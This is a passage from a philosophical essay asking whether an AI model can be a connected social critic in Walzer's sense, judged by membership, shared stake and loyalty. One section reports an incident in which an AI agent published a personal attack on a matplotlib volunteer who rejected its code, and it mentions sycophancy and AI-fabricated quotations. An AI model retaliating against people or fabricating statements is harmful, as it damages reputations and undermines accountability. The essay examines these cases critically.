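Much of what members know is also never written down. Suppose a parish's rules let any adult speak at its annual meeting, but every member knows that nobody under fifty does. A twenty-five-year-old member would also know who would disapprove if she spoke. A model that has only the rulebook would miss all this and describe the parish as open.

A model also arrives with standards of its own. Walzer describes a missionary who measures the natives by an external standard, "carried, as it were, in his luggage". The missionary can become a critic later, if his ideas take root in the local culture and he settles in along with them. Many of a model's standards come from its developer. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the character the company wants the models to have. They hope that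 people from many ethical traditions will find Claude sensible and "culturally savvy", and where neutrality is impossible they aim for judgements that a wide range of people can be comfortable with. This is a reasonable aim for something that talks to everyone, but it differs from that of Amos, who had one people to convince and made many of them very uncomfortable.

### Taking part

Walzer insists that the prophets weren't lonely eccentrics. Amos joined an argument that was already going on. Israelites did justice at the city gates and argued about religion in the streets, and he can hardly have been the first to notice that lenders were breaking the law of the pledge.

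In a way, models have joined many arguments. A parish secretary may use one to write the newsletter, a parishioner to draft a complaint about it, and the priest to shorten the sermon. Few human outsiders have had this much influence on a community's daily talk, so it would be odd to call the model simply external to the parish.

Still, a chatbot participates in a peculiar way. Social criticism in Walzer's sense happens in public, where other members can join in, but a chatbot mostly talks to people one at a time. If two hundred parishioners separately ask it whether the parish treats its young people fairly, none of them will hear the others' objections or know that the others asked, so the parish as a whole won't have discussed the question.

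Continuity is another difficulty. A member who argued last spring that the hall was too expensive to keep may have to explain this spring why she wants a new floor for it. Askell and colleagues note that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as many instances at once. One instance might write the youth group's letter of protest while another writes the reply, and neither would have any record that Claude was writing both. Memory features partly address the lack of memory, though they usually store information about a user rather than a parish, and they do nothing about simultaneous instances.

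Anthropic also wants Claude to hold back by default. Askell and colleagues want people across the political spectrum to see it as fair, and they ask it not to volunteer political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do not. Walzer's local judge objects and remonstrates whether or not anyone has asked him. The comparison with professionals is only partly apt, because a pharmacist who keeps her politics to herself at work can still go to the council meeting in the evening, while a model's professional manner covers nearly everything it does in the community.

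### A man from Judah

Amos was not a citizen of the kingdom he criticised. He kept flocks at Tekoa in Judah, the southern Israelite kingdom, and crossed the border to preach at Beth-El, a royal shrine in the northern kingdom, Israel. Walzer deliberately sets the division aside because the two kingdoms "share a history and a law" and prophets moved freely between them. That seems to help the case for counting a model as a member. If shared law and history can make up for the lack of citizenship, a critic that knows the law and the history might not need to come from the place at all.

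In Amos 7, the priest Amaziah treats the prophet as an outsider, telling him to go back to Judah and earn his bread and prophesy there, because Beth-El belongs to the king. Amos answers that he was a herdsman until God took him from his flock and sent him to prophesy to Israel, which he calls God's people. He doesn't claim to be a northerner himself. In Walzer's reading, Amos appeals to religious tradition and Amaziah appeals only to reason of state.

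So recognition doesn't have to come from whoever is in charge. Walzer quotes the biblical scholar Moshe Greenberg, who wrote that the prophets trusted they had "advocates in the hearts of their audience". People at the shrine could hear their own law in what a southerner said and accept that he had a right to remind them of it, whatever the priest thought.

Whether the people at Beth-El would accept criticism from a model depends on what it means to share a law. A Philistine scholar could have learned the Exodus code by heart without becoming an Israelite. Amos was bound by that code. The same God had freed his ancestors, and if he had taken a poor man's cloak in pledge, he too would have had to return it by nightfall. A model can recite the law of the pledge, as the scholar could, but nobody will ever ask it to return a cloak. Amos's case therefore shows that a critic need not be a citizen,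 but not that he can be free of the law he preaches, and I doubt that the people at Beth-El would have thought the two were the same.

### The stranger who stays

Walzer says that marginal critics are like the stranger described by the German sociologist Georg Simmel, "in but not wholly of their society". In a short essay of 1908, Simmel distinguishes the stranger, who comes today and stays tomorrow without ever quite settling, from the wanderer, who moves on. His usual example is the trader who arrives when other people already own all the land, and he has the history of European Jews in mind. The stranger belongs to the group, much as its poor do, and his position in it combines nearness with distance.

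Parts of the essay fit a chatbot well. Simmel observes that people confide in strangers things they hide from those close to them. He also thinks that strangers can be more objective because no local faction has a hold on them, and he cites Italian cities that brought in judges from elsewhere because every native was entangled in some family or party. These judges complicate Walzer's contrast between the imperial judge and the local one, because the citizens wanted them for being outsiders. But the citizens had also invited them, and no colony invited its imperial judge, so the Italian example supports consulting an outsider more than submitting to one.

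Simmel also notes a drawback. In an uprising, the side under attack tends to claim that foreign agitators stirred it up. A young parishioner who repeats a model's criticism can likewise expect to be told that a chatbot put the idea into her head.

The stranger has to live among people who may never fully accept him, and Walzer thinks this kind of discomfort drives marginal critics. A model's connection to the community is just as ambiguous, but there is little sign that the ambiguity is difficult for it, so it seems to lack what Walzer thinks turns strangers into critics.

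### Keeping score

Some philosophers would say that all this misses what membership in a practice consists of. Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment that other people may ask you to justify. If a parish treasurer says that the roof fund has enough money, the others may rely on her word, ask to see the accounts, and stop believing her if the accounts show a shortfall. She treats their claims the same way. Everyone keeps score of what everyone else is committed to and entitled to say. Brandom's view is a form of inferentialism, on which a claim's meaning lies in what counts as a reason for it and what follows from it.

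*Asymmetric Communication* applies this to language models and finds that only people keep score in the relevant sense. They check a model's statements and accept or reject them. They alone answer for the consequences, and what the model's output counts for depends on what they do with it. The paper holds that this asymmetry is structural and that greater ability won't change it.

*Asymmetric Communication* addresses an obvious objection, that models seem to know something about themselves. Some can estimate what they know or describe habits they acquired in training. In one experiment, a researcher planted the representation of a concept in a model's internal activity, and the model could sometimes, but unreliably, report it. The paper accepts these findings but denies that they bear on standing. It argues that they show a model's reports can have the right causes, whereas a commitment requires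 a position among other people who can challenge you, penalise you and withdraw your entitlements. Testing a system in isolation cannot show that it has such a position.

That seems right about tests, but users already meet something that looks like scorekeeping when a chatbot points out that they said the opposite ten minutes ago. On the paper's view, presumably, this is a challenge only if the user treats it as one. Many users do, and they defend themselves or back down. If people confer standing, then a parish that minuted a model's objections and required the treasurer to answer them would be conferring some. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. One obstacle is that little happens to a model when people stop believing it, whereas the treasurer would lose her reputation and probably her post.

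Models can usefully be compared with young children. Adults correct a four-year-old far more than she corrects them, and they don't hold her to most of what she says. But they treat her as someone who will one day correct others and be held to what she says, and this helps her become that person. Nobody has yet settled whether to treat models this way.

### Treatment before status

David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, two philosophers of technology, hold relational views of moral status in general. On these views, people first meet a thing and respond to it, and its status comes out of that relationship. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) summarises their positions. Gunkel argues against the usual "properties approach", which finds out what a thing is, and in particular whether it can suffer, before deciding how to treat it. Coeckelbergh holds that moral status grows through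 social practices. For example, a family that names one of its hens may find that it can't eat that hen, though the bird hasn't changed.

The relational view fits the part of membership that consists in being recognised. The people at Beth-El did not examine Amos's inner life before deciding whether he was one of them. If a village came to treat a model as one of its own, a relational philosopher could say that the model had become a member, and that asking what it is "really" like is the wrong question.

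Pasandi and Pasandi also report an experiment by Ladak and colleagues, in which 1,163 people judged AI systems with different combinations of features. Four features made people more willing to give a system moral consideration: a physical body, helpful behaviour towards others, making its own decisions, and expressing emotion. Pasandi and Pasandi take this as support for the relational approach, since people were reasoning from behaviour and not from proof of consciousness. But the result is also a reason to be wary of that approach. A company can build all four features into a product and has a commercial motive to do so, which makes the recognition they produce poor evidence that an AI system has joined a community.

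The place people give a model also depends on its maker. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a Harvard Business School study of Replika, an AI companion app. Some users had given their companion a real place in their lives, and their mental health measurably declined when the company changed the companions' personalities overnight without consulting users.

Relational views also face the older objection that if status depends on how people treat you, people whom everyone mistreats seem to have no status to appeal to. Communities have often refused to recognise women, slaves and foreigners who lived and worked among them, and those refusals were wrong when they happened. A relational philosopher can answer that the existing relationships already deserved a better response, but this brings back the idea that something about a person makes one response better than another. In any case, a critic needs more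 than moral consideration, since a family can spare a hen without giving it a say in how the family lives.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) starts with an outsider, an extraterrestrial called TJ who lands on Earth with no apparent means of leaving, speaks English and gets on with people. Before TJ is allowed into society, a panel of philosophers has to work out where TJ stands in the moral community. Semler thinks their intuitions may well fail them, so they need a theory of what a moral agent is and a way to tell whether TJ fits it. It might matter, for instance, if TJ's head contained a control room full of shrunken humans.

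Gunkel would probably expect TJ's neighbours to have settled the matter before the panel reported. That may be right, but the neighbours could be making a mistake that the panel would catch. In a thesis dated January 2025, Semler concludes that the AI systems of the time lacked the mental states needed for intentional action and had only minimal moral competence. Semler thinks future systems could be moral agents even without consciousness, but that lacking it would still keep them out of certain roles in the moral community.

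The remark about roles helps because membership usually involves several permissions, which a community can grant separately. A parish might reasonably let a model check its accounts, and even object to them, but find it absurd for the model to be a child's godparent. If so, the role of critic may be easier for a model to get than most others.

### Which community?

In the book of Amos, God tells Israel, "You only have I known of all the families of the earth". Walzer thinks the line could have come from Amos's own heart, since the prophet knew one nation and one history. A popular model talks to people from nearly every nation in an afternoon. Belonging to several communities isn't a problem in itself. A nurse in Lagos can be a Nigerian, a Catholic and an Arsenal supporter, and each group counts her as its own. But when these memberships conflict she has to choose, sometimes losing something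 she values. A model that adopts one community's assumptions in one conversation and another's in the next doesn't have to reconcile them.

An analysis in the law and security publication Lawfare raises a version of this difficulty about Anthropic's document. The document relies heavily on the idea of good character, but virtue ethics traditionally presupposes a *polis*, a community with shared practices and a common idea of the good life. Claude's users don't share such a community, and many ethical traditions put family or collective harmony ahead of individual autonomy. According to the analysis, the document is an attempt, in the manner of Rawls, to state principles that citizens with very different outlooks could all accept. Walzer compared such principles to the design of a decent hotel room, which has the merit of accommodating people from anywhere but is not their home.

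A model might instead belong to a wider community that contains the smaller ones. Walzer allows for this in a footnote about close-knit groups such as the Amish and Hasidic Jews in the United States. He thinks smaller and more beleaguered communities offer less to critics from within, who may have to appeal to Protestantism, to Judaism more generally or to American liberalism. A model knows these wider traditions very well, so its criticism of American liberalism could be about as well informed as a native's. Its criticism of an Amish district would be more like that of a well-read Protestant outsider who shares a good deal with the Amish but has never attended their services.

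That gives a model some claim to be an insider, but the claim gets weaker the more particular the community is. Membership matters most to Walzer's argument in the more particular communities, because he admired criticism that was concrete and particular. He also thought that distant readers of Amos would learn the practice of criticism from the prophet but have to supply the content from their own societies. People can use a model in much the same way if they bring the local knowledge themselves.

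### Guest workers

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer treats membership as the first good that a political community has to distribute. The existing members distribute it, so a stranger can't become a member by deciding to be one. Members owe some help to strangers in desperate need, but beyond that they may choose whom to admit, in line with their own understanding of what their community is.

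Walzer argues that a country's freedom to choose its members has a limit, which he explains through the guest workers whom countries such as West Germany and Switzerland recruited after the Second World War. They did jobs that citizens avoided, on temporary permits, with little prospect of citizenship and the threat of deportation if they made trouble. Defenders of the system pointed out that the workers had come voluntarily and knew the terms. Walzer replies that agreeing to terms once, at the border, may be enough for a contract but does not justify ruling over somebody for years. A country may refuse to let foreign workers in, but if it lets them live there, work in its economy and obey its laws, it must give them the chance to become citizens. Citizens who instead keep them as a permanent class of live-in servants are tyrants, however democratic they are among themselves.

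A model looks rather like a permanent guest worker. It does work that people would rather not do, at all hours, and has no say in the rules. Askell and colleagues also compare Claude to an employee, but concede that it differs from a human one in its rights and freedoms, its compensation, and the kind of consent it has given to the role.

The argument about guest workers still doesn't carry over to models as it stands. A model doesn't live in any particular place, and the law applies to the company that runs it. Most importantly, Walzer objects to tyranny, which requires a victim. If a model has no interests of its own, making it work without a vote doesn't wrong it. Askell and colleagues call Claude's moral status deeply uncertain and don't rule out that it has interests that matter. If it does, the point about consent would be stronger for Claude than for the guest workers, who at least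 chose to come.

So the argument applies to AI systems only conditionally. If a community came to believe its models had interests, it could no longer keep them indefinitely as useful residents with no prospect of anything more. It would have to admit them to some form of membership or stop using them as it does. Even then, Walzer demands only that the guest worker be protected from other people's unchecked power. Citizenship would give him a vote and the right to speak at the meeting, but it would not make the others regard him as one of them. Immigrants can hold full citizenship and still be treated as outsiders.

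### What a developer can confer

Anthropic describes Claude partly as a newcomer. Askell and colleagues call it "a new sort of entity facing reality afresh", which need not think of itself as a science-fiction robot or a digital human. They also say that it came mainly out of "a vast wealth of human experience" and may be humanlike in many ways. An ordinary newcomer brings a foreign past to an unfamiliar place, but on this description Claude has no past of its own and brings the community's instead.

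Parts of the document go further and treat Claude as a participant. It expresses the hope that Claude and its successors will help to solve humanity's old problems as "a collaborative and active participant" rather than a tool. The title page lists several Claude models among the authors, and the acknowledgements call them colleagues. Anthropic has also committed to interviewing models before it retires them and recording their preferences about future models. These are small acts of recognition within one company.

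The Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* objects to this way of talking, arguing that a governing document that describes a model as akin to a person sets a precedent that carries risks for users. It singles out the comparison between Claude and an experienced senior professional. Askell and colleagues partly answer this objection by explaining that they use words like "virtue" because they expect a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts. That explains why the language might be useful for training, but it doesn't address the risk that a user who reads the same language will conclude that a colleague is talking to her.

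A developer can't make its model a member of anyone else's community. Anthropic is like an agency that recruits workers abroad. The agency can teach them the language and vouch for their character, but the host country decides whether they become citizens, and the neighbours decide whether to invite them in. Askell and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say the relationship between Claude and humanity is "still being worked out", and they ask what Claude and Anthropic owe each other. A parish deciding whether to treat a model's criticism as coming from one of its own would have to ask instead what the parish and the model owe each other, and at present most parishes would say they owe each other nothing.

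## Shared fate: what the critic has at stake

A parishioner who argues against selling the church hall may have nowhere to hold her daughter's wedding party if she loses. She will also have to face the treasurer next Sunday, and if her figures were wrong, people will remember. A model can make the same argument without running any of these risks. Walzer says little in his lectures about what a critic stands to lose. He comes closer in *Social Criticism and Social Theory*, an essay on what kind of person a good critic has to be.

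### Courage, compassion and a good eye

The essay began as a lecture in 1999 for the 75th anniversary of the Institute for Social Research, whose members, the "Frankfurt School", built large theories of modern society to criticise it. Walzer asked whether critics need such a theory. When the philosopher Axel Honneth, who works in the school's tradition, wrote a critical response, Walzer reprinted most of the lecture with his answers to Honneth inserted. He warns that the exchange is entirely his own construction.

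Walzer's best example is a passage in which Max Horkheimer wrote that around 1900 a man crossed the street as he chose, but that now twenty or thirty people watch the light and wait for orders. Walzer points out that people waiting at a traffic light are often talking to one another, perhaps about politics. Horkheimer had a respectable theory of mass society and had imagined the street to fit it. Walzer concludes that a good theory can help a critic but isn't enough, and he turns to the critic's character.

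Walzer has mostly moral courage in mind. East European dissidents risked prison, but a critic in a liberal society more often has to face the anger of people close to her, who ask, "That's what our enemies say about us. How can you also say it?" Walzer thinks the best critics are "fearful of criticizing those nearest to them" and do it anyway. He values the fear because it comes from closeness, which also gives their criticism its intimacy and its grasp of detail. On this view, people who enjoy outraging their neighbours are reckless rather than brave, and they no longer need to understand the people they offend.

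A critic also has to sympathise with her society's victims, whether they are strangers or relatives, or her anger will be misdirected. Walzer thinks that John Stuart Mill probably learned about the subjection of women from Harriet Taylor, but Mill was able to take in the distress and anger she described. Compassion can also go too far, and a guilt-ridden critic may adopt the victims' view of everything and give up his own judgement. Walzer's comment that "the other side needs criticism too" would fit Sartre and the FLN.

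Walzer uses "a good eye" to mean a readiness to look at the world and acknowledge what is there. During the Vietnam war, some American intellectuals were so committed to the theory of totalitarianism that they couldn't see what their own country was doing. When somebody asks whether he sees the war against the totalitarian enemy, a critic with a good eye answers, "I see burning villages." Even he can go wrong, because the burning villages were only part of the war and he may refuse to consider the rest.

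Walzer presents this account as a new description of the connected critic, and says that the three virtues "constitute and sustain the connection". Only courage requires the critic to have something to lose, since she can't be brave about a danger she doesn't face. Mill attacked laws that favoured husbands like him, yet Walzer still lists him among the critics who got it right.

### Honneth's objection

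Honneth thinks that this interest in character gives in to a contemporary habit of personalising intellectual issues. He would rather ask whether a critic can write texts that can subvert social myths. Owen (2010), reviewing Honneth's *Pathologies of Reason*, notes that Honneth has come to recognise the role of rhetoric in effective criticism. Honneth discusses rhetoric in the book's appendix, *Idiosyncrasy as a Tool of Knowledge*, whose subtitle mentions the "normalized intellectual", his term for the commentator who joins everyday public debate and keeps within the limits of what the public will accept.

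Honneth's true social critic can't be compassionate in Walzer's sense, because he describes injuries that the victims haven't yet perceived and so has nobody to feel them with. His isolation leaves him cold and bitter. Walzer finds this figure hard to admire and compares him to Milton's Satan. Walzer also denies that discussing character is a contemporary habit, since Luther, Voltaire and Rousseau all discussed their opponents' characters. And if many critics fail, as Honneth admits, it seems sensible to ask which personal qualities the successful ones have.

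Honneth is right that readers can judge a text without knowing its author. They can see that Horkheimer's description of pedestrians is poorly observed without knowing who wrote it, and Walzer concedes that people who are cruel to their neighbours can be powerful critics, even of cruelty. A machine could also pass Honneth's test more easily than Walzer's, because a text can expose a myth whether or not its author has any virtues. But Honneth's test works best where readers can check the text for themselves. His critic reports pain that even the sufferers haven't noticed, so readers can check very little. They have good reason to wonder why he is telling them this and what happens to him if he is wrong.

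### What a stake is good for

A stake can give a critic a motive to get things right, show that she is sincere, and make her answerable for her mistakes. The parishioner's stake does all three, so it is easy to treat them as a single advantage.

She has a motive to be accurate because she will live with the result. If she exaggerates how sound the hall is and the parish keeps it, she will be helping to pay for the new roof. The fear that Walzer describes adds to this motive, because someone who dreads hurting her friends is likely to check that an accusation is fair before making it.

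Answerability depends on what people can do to a critic afterwards. A hired auditor gains nothing if a firm prospers, but he can lose his licence over a false report. A tenant who criticises her landlord's policy in an unsigned leaflet to her neighbours has to live with that policy, but nobody can ask her to explain or withdraw what she wrote.

A listener's confidence in a critic's sincerity should depend on what the critic risks by speaking. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a critic means well. Speaking up makes people unpopular, so only 30% of those who wish the community well do it, and only 5% of those who wish it ill. Out of 100 well-wishers and 100 ill-wishers, 35 will speak, and 30 of them mean well, so the listener should raise the figure to about 86%. If speaking carries no penalty and 90% of both groups do it, 90 of the 180 speakers mean well, and the figure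 stays at 50%.

The rates in this table are all invented, including two further cases that bear on Walzer's remarks about courage.

| Situation | Well-wishers who speak | Ill-wishers who speak | Chance that a speaker means well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking is costly for everyone | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Speaking is free for everyone | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Speaking is costly, but ill-wishers enjoy giving offence | 30% | 30% | 50% |
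| Speaking is costly for friends and free for enemies | 30% | 90% | 25% |

Criticism is evidence of goodwill to the extent that well-wishers speak more often than ill-wishers, and the size of the penalty matters only through its effect on that ratio. A much harsher penalty that cut the rates to 3% and 0.5% would still leave an 86% chance that a critic is a well-wisher. Gleeful critics weaken the evidence because unpopularity doesn't deter them. They also help to explain the angry question about repeating what enemies say. If most of the criticism a community hears comes from enemies, who lose nothing by it, a listener who knows nothing else about the speaker has some reason to be suspicious.

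### A critic with nothing to lose

A model that criticises a city's rent policy doesn't rent a flat there and can't be homeless, so it lacks the tenant's motive for getting the policy right, though its criticism may still be accurate. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) uses Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant, whose honesty we can question, and a source of information such as a thermometer. A thermometer has no stake in the weather, but we can rely on it because we can check its calibration. Petruzella observes that people mostly treat chatbots as informants, arguing with them and getting annoyed when they are evasive. But people could rely on a model as they rely on a thermometer if they could calibrate it. They can compare its rent figures with official records, but there is no such record of how unjust the rents are.

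A model knows a place only through what people tell it, so it has much the same trouble with the good eye that Horkheimer did. Even if a user shows it photographs, she decides what to photograph. It may do better in one respect than the intellectuals Walzer complains about, since it has no reputation staked on any theory and will usually set out the evidence against a theory when a user asks.

Mill's example is encouraging for AI critics, because he learned about a harm from someone who suffered it, and a model's training text includes the testimony of a great many sufferers. It is doubtful whether a model feels anything for them, but Walzer wants compassion partly for its effect on the criticism, and a model can often work out who is being hurt and how. A model is more exposed to the excess of this virtue, because a sycophantic one can surrender its judgement even without the guilt that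 leads Walzer's critics to do so.

The comparison fails on courage, because a model has no friends in the parish who will stop calling and can criticise the parish as easily as praise it. Its criticism therefore gives the listener no evidence of good will, just as in the invented case where speaking carries no risk. Its training text includes the words of dissidents who went to prison for them, and it can write sentences very like theirs. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes this kind of inheritance as the artifacts of testimony without the standing of a speaker. Such sentences could still be true and might move people, but any bravery a reader admired in them would be the dissidents'.

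Researchers may find a test of sincerity that doesn't depend on what the critic stands to lose, because they can look inside a model as nobody can look inside a parishioner. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained an open model to act on certain preferences and saved two versions of it, one whose statements about its preferences matched its behaviour and one whose statements didn't. It then compared the mechanisms inside the two versions, for instance by disabling particular layers, to find out whether a model says something about itself because it is true, or says it for some other reason and happens to be right. It tested its measure on 32 such pairs. A successor to this method might one day show whether a model that says it wishes a community well has any such disposition. That would be much harder to establish than a preference acquired in an experiment, and the parish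 would have to take the researchers' word for it.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker must be answerable to assert anything, that is, open to sanctions from the people it deals with. They think language models are not, even when developers have tuned them for correctness. Their reason, which Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, is that losing credibility can't be bad for a system without interests. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take a middle view in *Chatting with Bots* and call chatbots "proto-assertors". Even if they are right, Magnus and colleagues would deny that a chatbot can apologise, because it lacks first-person beliefs.

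An episode from February 2026 shows what can happen when a critic has nothing to lose. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews contributions to matplotlib, a widely used charting program, turned down code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. He had set the task aside so that new programmers could learn on it and join the project. The agent then published a personal attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post and not his. The agent had no stake in whether the project would have enough volunteers in five years.

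The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and printed quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars Technica has a reputation to protect, and it took the article down and admitted the fabrication. The agent had also published things about Shambaugh that he considered false, but it stayed active on the code-sharing site, and for some days nobody claimed to own it. Shambaugh points out that journalism, hiring and the law all assume that somebody can trace an action to a person and hold them to account.

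### Impartiality, dependence and sponsors

Having no stake can make a machine critic less biased, but it does not make the critic answerable. A defender of machine critics might say that they are better off without a stake, because the parishioner who wants the hall for a wedding has a motive to exaggerate its merits. The Italian cities that Simmel described brought in judges from elsewhere for this sort of reason, and there is some evidence that people credit AI with having no ulterior motive. A model can still pick up a bias from its training or from its developer's interests. We trust an auditor because he has no stake in the firm's profits but has a great deal to lose if his licence is taken away. A model has no stake in the profits either, but it also has no licence to lose.

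Another reply is that AI systems do share our fate, since they depend on people for electricity, chips, repairs and most of the writing they learn from, and would stop running if society collapsed. But dependence gives a thing a stake only if the thing can be better or worse off. A church organ also depends on its parish, but if the parish closes, the loss is the congregation's.

Nobody has settled whether AI systems can have something at stake, and asking them doesn't help much. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found that the standard denial of consciousness hardly occurs in the enormous body of text that models learn from first, but is common in the small set of example dialogues that developers use afterwards. Petruzella calls the wider problem the "credibility trap". If training shapes what a system says about its inner states, its claims, denials and expressions of doubt are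 all suspect. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) recommends that companies not train models simply to deny having such states, and that they publish any training incentives that bias models' self-reports.

Whether a model has interests may matter less to the question of shared fate than it first appears. If a model did have interests, perhaps in continuing to run or in not being altered, they would give it a stake in its developer's business and in the power supply. They might even make it answerable in Butlin and Viebahn's sense, if it could lose something by being wrong. But they wouldn't give it a stake in whether a parish sells its hall, or in most other matters people ask its opinion on.

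The most practical reply is that someone else can bear the consequences, and courts have begun to make companies do so. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by a German appeal court in Hamm that held a medical practice liable for misleading claims its website chatbot made to consumers. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, and a 2024 Canadian decision was similar. Live Science's opinion piece *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* reports that a Munich court has also ruled, subject to appeal, that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries.

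Löhr doubts that a company can fully stand in for its chatbot, and imagines a future assistant that keeps learning after its owner buys it. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six, and it doesn't. The company's technicians find no fault, because making mistakes is part of how the product learns. The assistant seemed to take on a commitment to the owner, but neither the company nor the engineer made that commitment, and the assistant can't answer for it. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and prefers the first. The German rulings suggest that companies will have to answer for more than Löhr expects, at least where a chatbot gets a fact wrong. But criticism usually mixes fact and judgement, and it is hard to see what a parish could sue for if a chatbot unfairly called it heartless.

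A developer's risk is also poor evidence of a model's sincerity. If a company lets its model criticise a government that could ban the product, we learn something about the company but little about any single criticism, which the company probably never saw.

A person who puts her name to a model's criticism can do more. She has to face the treasurer and defend the figures, so her willingness to do it is evidence that she, at least, means well. Matplotlib already had a rule of this kind. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back* explains that the project had begun to require a human contact who could take responsibility for each contribution, after receiving a flood of poor AI-generated code. Shambaugh rejected MJ Rathbun's code because the agent had no such contact. He reports that the person running the agent eventually came forward and called the whole thing a social experiment, but did so anonymously,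 so he still had nobody to hold to account.

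## Loyalty: to whom a model is committed

A person can be loyal to a community without having a stake in it. A priest who has retired to another town loses nothing when his old parish sells its hall, but he may still write to tell the parishioners that they are making a mistake. He cares how they get on, and he will go on caring if they ignore him. A model with nothing at stake might therefore also be loyal, but it would need somebody to be loyal to. It serves its developer, the business that builds it into a product, and the user, and the community it criticises may be none of these.

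### Recognising a relationship and affirming it

The American philosopher Richard Rorty, like Walzer, thought that good critics are loyal members who address their fellow citizens as "we". A 1998 critique of both men divides loyalty into three components. A loyal person recognises that she stands in a relationship, affirms that relationship, and holds values or local principles that go with it. These components can conflict. Loyalty is reflective and allows for distance when the values matter most, but it becomes unquestioning commitment when affirmation does. The critique argues that Rorty and Walzer confuse recognition with affirmation, as if a critic who sees that power has put her in a certain position must also approve of being in it.

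Angelina Grimké grew up in a slave-owning family in Charleston, moved north, and in 1836 published an appeal asking the Christian women of the South to work against slavery. She understood the position she was born into and rejected it. But she affirmed her relationship with these women, whom she still addressed as friends, and argued from the Bible they shared. Walzer would surely count her as connected, so his critic can choose which relationships to affirm.

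Some of Walzer's wording still invites the charge. He says that the old and the young, his examples of people who stand a little to the side, have some commitment to the success of their society's major economic and political enterprises. In Grimké's Charleston the major enterprise was growing crops with slave labour, and the people who did the work had good reason to want it to fail.

A good model can recognize that a company trained it, owns it and can withdraw it, and can explain this to a user, without affirming anything. Askell and colleagues also hope for affirmation. They want Claude to endorse its values on reflection and regard them as its own. But the training that gives a model its values also shapes what it says about them, so its stated endorsement is weak evidence that it affirms them.

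A model has one component of loyalty, values, in abundance. It can argue from Israelite law, Catholic social teaching or the Declaration of Independence, and on the 1998 account this ought to make its loyalty the reflective sort. But values alone don't create an attachment to anyone. A Brazilian who admires the French idea of equality and argues from it brilliantly isn't loyal to France for that reason. A sycophantic model has the opposite deficiency, because it affirms its user whatever she has done, regardless of principle.

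### Said and the Canaanites

Walzer's quarrel with Edward Said, the Palestinian-American literary critic, centred on the worry that loyalty makes a critic blind. New Lines Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the Debate Between Edward Said and Michael Walzer* retells the quarrel and takes Said's side. In *Exodus and Revolution* (1985), Walzer treated the Israelites' escape from Egypt as the pattern for later liberation movements. He got the idea from a Baptist sermon he heard in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1960, which linked the story to the struggle of Black Southerners. He also used the story to defend a moderate Zionism, in which a people slowly learns to govern itself, against a messianic kind that expects a sudden redemption.

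Said called his review "A Canaanite Reading", after the people already living in the promised land, whom Deuteronomy commands the Israelites to drive out or kill. Walzer acknowledged the command and cited rabbis who held that it had lapsed because nobody could still identify the peoples it named. By New Lines Magazine's count, he gave the subject four of his book's 200 pages. Said thought that a reader who identified so closely with the Israelites had lost sight of everyone else in the story, just as people who identified with Zionism had lost sight of the Palestinians. He asked whether intimacy with one's people rules out critical distance, and whether a critic who risks isolation deserves more respect than a "loyal member of the complicit majority".

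Walzer replied that he had been consistent all his life. Said had attacked his remark about "making them go", meaning that a new state might help some of its people to leave, and Walzer answered that he was being realistic about the partitions that come with national self-determination. He then raised Said's own loyalties, since Said advised Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization. He also suggested that a Palestinian Christian, facing an increasingly militant Islam, would naturally reject religious politics altogether, but that Walzer himself could not, because Judaism partly determines the culture of the Jews.

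New Lines Magazine dismisses Walzer's reply about Arafat as whataboutery, which is a little unfair. Walzer holds that people who advise the powerful are badly placed to criticise them, and he was entitled to apply this to Said. But the reply shows only that both men had loyalties. His reply about religion is weaker. Belonging to a minority might explain why Said noticed the Canaanites, but it doesn't make them any less important, and Walzer thinks that many of the best critics write from the margins.

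Walzer's loyalty to Israel hasn't stopped him from criticising it. In a September 2024 New York Times piece, he condemned its use of exploding pagers against Hezbollah, but he maintained that the war itself was just. New Lines Magazine sees this as a sign that his loyalty limits what he will question. That may be so, but his theory of war has always separated the justice of a war from the way an army fights it, so this case doesn't show whether his position comes from loyalty or from his theory.

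Amos, Walzer's favourite prophet, offers a better reply to Said than Walzer's own. Near the end of the book of Amos, God reminds Israel that he brought them up from Egypt, but also brought the Philistines from Caphtor and the Arameans from Kir. Walzer quotes these lines at the end of his lectures and concludes that each nation can have its own deliverance and its own prophecy. So a loyal critic can tell his people that their neighbours have their own story. The minimal code would also protect the Canaanites, since Amos condemned Gaza for carrying off a whole population. Walzer therefore has the principles he needs. But Said objects that an affectionate critic may be slow to apply them to his own side, and Walzer's replies do not remove that worry.

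### Baldwin and the sound core

James Baldwin, the Black American essayist and novelist, was a member of the society he criticised and said so. Balfour's *The Appeal of Innocence* (1999) uses his essays to argue that Walzer evades racial injustice by drawing three boundaries, which separate members from non-members, critics from certain relations of power, and the "core" of a people's experience from the brutalities of its history. The boundary around the core is the most damaging, because Walzer's critic calls people back to their fundamental values. If slavery lies outside the core, a critic can describe it as a departure from what America really is.

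Baldwin sometimes wrote this way himself. In "Nobody Knows My Name", he urges everyone who loves the country to take a hard look at themselves to recover the standard of freedom with which it began. Balfour recognises the tension but thinks that the essays taken together treat freedom as a responsibility that Americans have never fully accepted, which would mean there is nothing to recover.

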